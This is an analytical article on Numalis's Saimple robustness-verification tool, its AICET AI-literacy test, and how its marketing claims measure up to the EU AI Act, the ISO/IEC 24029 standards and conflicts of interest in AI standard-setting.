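Numalis sells help with choosing disturbances, tests and thresholds for a particular product, and was marketing this help for the AI Act before any European standard existed. In a summer 2024 notice, *Is your business ready for the EU AI Act?*, the company warned of fines and legal action, gave August 2026 as the deadline for high-risk systems and offered "early bird pricing". Customers could get help with explaining a system's decisions, demonstrating its robustness and preparing compliance documents.

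The EU has since postponed the high-risk rules by at least a year. Firms that bought early paid for evidence before anyone knew what a harmonised standard would require, and the requirements for robustness are still unknown. Their money was not necessarily wasted, because a fragile network is easier to fix before release than after. Demand for help with documents may also fall. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary of the July amendments, more companies can now use simplified documentation templates, which notified bodies must accept. The newly eligible companies have fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million.

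Two undated versions of the company's slides show how the offer grew. In one, Numalis presents itself mainly as the maker of Saimple. In the other, which is probably later, Numalis sells a package in three parts:

- **Organisation:** consulting, auditing and training for Article 9, under which providers must manage a high-risk system's risks throughout its life.
- **People:** an inventory, evaluation and certification of staff competence for Article 4, on AI literacy.
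- **Product:** Saimple licences, maintenance and training for Article 15.

Certification has the largest potential market, because Article 4 covers AI systems in general and the other two articles cover only high-risk ones. The slides mistakenly place the Act's transparency duties in Article 52, where the 2021 proposal had them, instead of Article 50 of the adopted text.

### AICET and AI literacy

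The certification offer builds on AICET, the Artificial Intelligence Competence Evaluation Test. The University of Montpellier says it launched the project in early 2024 with Numalis, the company BionomeeX and the Montpellier metropolitan authority. Numalis' *Launch of the AFNOR Spec for AICET* describes three levels: general understanding, advanced user and expert. At each level, candidates answer questions on theory, applications, practical implementation, law and ethics, and general knowledge of the field. The partners want AICET to become the "TOEIC of AI", after the English test that many employers use in hiring.

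AFNOR published the specification behind the test on 4 October 2024 as an AFNOR Spec. A group of interested organisations writes this kind of document, often within months, and it does not need the public enquiry and broad consensus that AFNOR requires for a full French standard. The university overstated this in a headline announcing that the tests had received "AFNOR certification". AFNOR had issued a document describing how to test people, which is different from certifying the test or anyone who passes it.

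Article 4, as adopted in 2024, requires providers and deployers to take measures so that their staff have a sufficient level of AI literacy. It does not require an exam or a certificate. The level depends on the setting in which staff use the system and the people it affects. A recruiter who works with software that scores CVs, for example, needs to know when the scores are unreliable, which a general test such as AICET may not cover. AICET could still help an employer find gaps in staff knowledge and record that it looked for them.

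If the July 2026 amendments relaxed the Article 4 duty, the legal case for buying certification would be even weaker. Orrick's list of eight changes for companies to prioritise does not include Article 4, so employers should check the amended wording before they buy a test for legal reasons.

### What Saimple handles and produces

Customers can use Saimple online or install it on their own machines, and developers can build it into their automatic testing. According to the slides, it handles decision trees, random forests, support vector machines and several types of neural network, including object detectors. The data can be images, time series or tables. Numalis listed language applications, such as chatbots, speech-to-text and report summaries, as "on going R&D", so a provider of a chatbot that screens job applicants could not rely on Saimple when Numalis made the slides.

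Saimple has three main kinds of output. A *robustness map* shows every example in the validation data as a coloured point, from blue for stable to yellow for unstable, so a developer can see where the unstable ones cluster. *Explanations* highlight the parts of an input that most influenced the decision. *Audit reports* record the tests, the results and any corrections, and trace them to the requirements they were meant to meet.

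The robustness figures in these outputs mean little without their scale. In one slide, a selected point on the map is labelled "Delta max: 0.00225", presumably the largest disturbance for which Saimple could guarantee the class, but Numalis gives no unit. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they often do, 0.00225 is little more than half of one brightness level in an ordinary image with 256 levels. Any other such image would differ from the original by at least one full level in some pixel, so the guarantee would cover only the original. Numalis may have picked a weak point on purpose.

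### A tunnel camera, from domain of use to audit report

Suppose a company develops a classifier that labels images from road tunnel cameras "clear" or "blocked", and a "blocked" label stops the traffic. The system would probably be high-risk, because Annex III includes safety components used in managing road traffic. In July 2026 the EU narrowed the definition of a safety component, but a system whose purpose is to prevent accidents should still qualify. The company would assess its own compliance through internal control.

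1. **Domain of use.** The provider limits the domain to fixed cameras, working lamps, wet or dry roads and no smoke.
2. **Disturbance.** From camera measurements, it decides that the label must hold when noise shifts each pixel independently by up to two brightness levels.
3. **Analysis.** It runs Saimple on 2,000 validation images, all of which the network labels correctly without noise. Using abstract interpretation, Saimple proves that the label holds for 1,700 of them.
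4. **Diagnosis.** On the robustness map, 240 of the other 300 images form a cluster. They come from cameras near the tunnel mouth. The explanations suggest that the network is reacting to the edge of a patch of sunlight on the road instead of to vehicles.
5. **Correction.** The developer adds training images from the tunnel mouth, retrains the network and repeats the analysis. The proof now covers 1,860 images. A separate search for failures finds 35 images whose label noise can change, and 105 remain undecided.
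6. **Audit report.** The provider records the domain, the noise limit, both versions of the network and all three final figures.

This work exposed a fault that an accuracy score of 100% had hidden, and it led to a better network. The provider can put the results in its technical documentation, but they cover only part of what Article 15 requires.

| Duty in Article 15 | What the audit report adds | What the provider still has to do |
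|---|---|---|
| Appropriate robustness | Results for one kind of noise | Justify the two-level limit; test glare, dirt and other disturbances |
| Declared accuracy | Results on 2,000 images | Choose a metric, measure it on representative data and state it in the instructions |
| Consistent performance over time | A baseline for later versions | Check performance after release, for example when the operator changes the lamps |
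| Resilience to faults | Nothing on broken cameras or lost connections | Add backups, a safe way to stop and a way for staff to take over |
| No harmful feedback loops | Nothing | Control what the system learns, if it keeps learning after release |
| Cybersecurity | Some evidence on very small malicious changes | Protect the training data and the system; test stronger attacks |

The biggest gap is smoke, which the provider left out of the domain even though drivers most need the system to work during a tunnel fire. *Companies developing compliance with requirements* (2025), from Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, advises that a high-risk system should detect when it is operating outside its domain and be able to stop in a controlled way. The tunnel operator would need a smoke detector, or some other trigger, that closes the road without relying on the classifier. Numalis's description of a system's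 life cycle includes monitoring for inputs outside the domain, so the company may be able to help with detection. A report on the classifier written before release would not show whether that monitoring works.

Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, give an idea of how much else an assessor might look at. They list seven checks for technical robustness and safety:

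- stress testing;
- detection of drift in the data;
- deliberate injection of faults;
- backup components;
- simulated attacks;
- handover to a human;
- calibration of confidence scores.

A stability proof would help mainly with the first of these and perhaps with simulated attacks. The list is not binding or exhaustive, but it is a reasonable reading of an article that covers whole systems and not just models.

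AESIA's guide gives an example of robustness testing without a formal tool, for software that detects false reports. The developer selects equal numbers of true and false reports, randomly changes 5% of the words in each and checks whether the classification stays the same. This is ordinary testing on text, a kind of data that Numalis still listed under research. On an older product page, *Neural network validation*, Numalis accepted that testing "will be enough in some cases" and presented formal proof as a way to answer an examiner's objections. Its slides take a stronger position, with the slogan that "probably" safe is unacceptable in critical applications.

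### What "ensures compliance" can mean

Numalis's strongest claim is that Saimple "ensures compliance" with the ISO/IEC 24029 standards. These standards cover how to assess a network, so only the assessment can comply with them. An assessor could follow Part 2 perfectly and still conclude that the network is dangerously fragile.

Saimple could plausibly do the calculations that Part 2 describes and record them in the right form. The user still has to supply a sensible domain, a realistic disturbance, the correct labels and a threshold, and software cannot guarantee that those choices are sound. The claim is also too broad, because only Part 2 was a finished standard by mid-2026, and it covers only neural networks, while Saimple also analyses decision trees. Numalis' *Saimple, Static Analyzer for AI Validation* is more defensible in saying that the tool uses techniques "described in" the series.

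In a product listing for a trade fair, Numalis argues that Saimple helps to meet the requirements of Part 2 because the company's chief executive, Ioualalen, edits that standard. This is a weak argument. His role makes it likely that his developers understand the text, but only tests of the software can show whether it implements the standard correctly.

Even a flawless assessment under Part 2 would give no presumption of conformity with the AI Act, because the Commission has not cited that standard in the Official Journal. The slides suggest a more direct link by describing the European trustworthiness framework as setting the requirements and referring to ISO/IEC 24029 for robustness. They treat the framework's text as settled, although its robustness part, prEN 18229-5, is unfinished. On its website, Numalis more carefully claims that following the international standards will bring a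 company "closer" to conformity. That claim is fair, because a provider would have a defined domain, documented tests and results to show an authority, and might be able to reuse them under the European standard.

### Editor, major contributor or author

Numalis describes its role in the ISO/IEC series in three different ways. "Editor" is accurate for Ioualalen. (The slides also call the company the "editor" of Saimple, apparently from the French *éditeur*, a software publisher.) "Major contributor" is plausible, but outsiders cannot judge this without seeing who proposed what. "Authors" overstates the company's role, because experts from many countries wrote the texts together.

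Numalis charges for the authority this description implies. In its trade-fair profile, *AI Governance and Validation by Standards Authors*, it promises guidance based on "the intent of the standards architects" and a precise definition of "appropriate robustness". A drafter can often explain why a clause exists, which may save a customer time. But customers, auditors and courts have to apply the text the committee adopted, whatever an individual drafter intended.

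Numalis also cannot settle what "appropriate" means in Article 15. In its reply to the European Ombudsman, the European Commission said it reviews standards against a checklist, under which they should avoid interpreting legal requirements. A consultant who offers a precise legal meaning therefore goes further than the standard itself is supposed to. Numalis can recommend a threshold and give technical reasons for it, but an authority may disagree.

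### Evidence from outside the company

Numalis cites Saimple's inclusion in the OECD and Confiance.ai catalogues of tools for trustworthy AI, and the slides describe it as integrated in IBM's watsonx.governance. These connections show that other organisations know the tool and that at least one could connect it to its own product, but they do not measure how well it works.

Numalis lists MLEAP among its projects, and it may be the one most relevant to the quality of Saimple. MLEAP concerns the guidelines of EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, for certifying AI models in aircraft. Taking part is a sign of expertise, but it is not an independent evaluation of Saimple, and a good result in aviation would not automatically carry over to recruitment or medical software.

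It is too early to expect evidence from AI Act assessments, because the high-risk duties do not apply yet. In the meantime, a buyer could ask how many cases Saimple proved on networks similar to the buyer's, how many it left undecided, how long it took and how its bounds compared with those of other tools. The slides give none of these results.

### Helping to write the rules and selling the tools

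Numalis contributes to the requirements for robustness and sells a means of meeting them. It also lists a project, NoLeFa, whose objective is "developing the framework for notified bodies regarding the AI Act". The company is thus involved in work on the rules, the evidence of conformity and the checking of that evidence. It advertises its "direct role in drafting these standards" in the trade-fair profile.

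One risk is that a company in this position could push for requirements that only formal methods can meet, or for terms that match its own software's output. It could also sell customers an early understanding of texts that their competitors cannot read. A framework for notified bodies could lead assessors to expect a particular kind of report. The AI Act requires notified bodies to be independent and restricts their consultancy work, but it sets no similar rule for experts who draft standards.

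None of this shows that Numalis has acted improperly, but outsiders have little way to check. CEN and CENELEC keep drafts confidential, and their code of conduct limits what participants may reveal about one another. According to the Commission, even the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed an expert, not the expert's employer.

The European Ombudsman's inquiry into this general problem examined the Commission's conduct, not that of Numalis or any other company. Corporate Europe Observatory had complained in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated AI standard-setting. It wanted the Commission to publish minutes, working documents and experts' affiliations, and to ensure that consultants declare their interests and clients.

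The Commission replied that drafting needs industry expertise and that companies are the main users of the standards. It also cited a survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of JTC 21. But an "independent" expert may be a consultant with paying clients, and a headcount does not show who writes the text.

The Ombudswoman closed the case on 25 November 2026. She found no maladministration, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She considered that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them, but she suggested ways to increase transparency. The law on drafts remains unsettled. She had pointed out in April that the EU's Court of Justice has recognised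 an overriding public interest in disclosing approved harmonised standards, but has not ruled on minutes or lists of participants.

There is a good case for letting companies like Numalis take part. Many people who understand neural-network robustness work for firms that could profit from it, and excluding them from a committee already short of experts would probably make the standard worse and delay it. Working-group consensus, the public enquiry, the national votes and the Commission's review all limit one company's influence. National governments and the European Parliament can also formally object to a standard after the Commission has cited it.

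These safeguards work better against a clause that would favour Saimple than against one that would increase demand for testing in general. Rival companies in the working group have strong reason to block special treatment for Saimple, but less reason to resist more testing, since testing laboratories and tool makers would all benefit. The providers who would pay for the tests have the opposite interest, but small ones may lack the time or expertise to argue about robustness methods. The Commission's review would not necessarily correct this imbalance. Its checklist covers whether tests are reproducible and appropriate, but the Commission says it cannot interfere with technical content that meets the law's objectives.

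Publishing each expert's employer and relevant commercial interests would help without excluding anyone. For example, if prEN 18229-5 called for formal proofs, readers could see which of its drafters sell such proofs.
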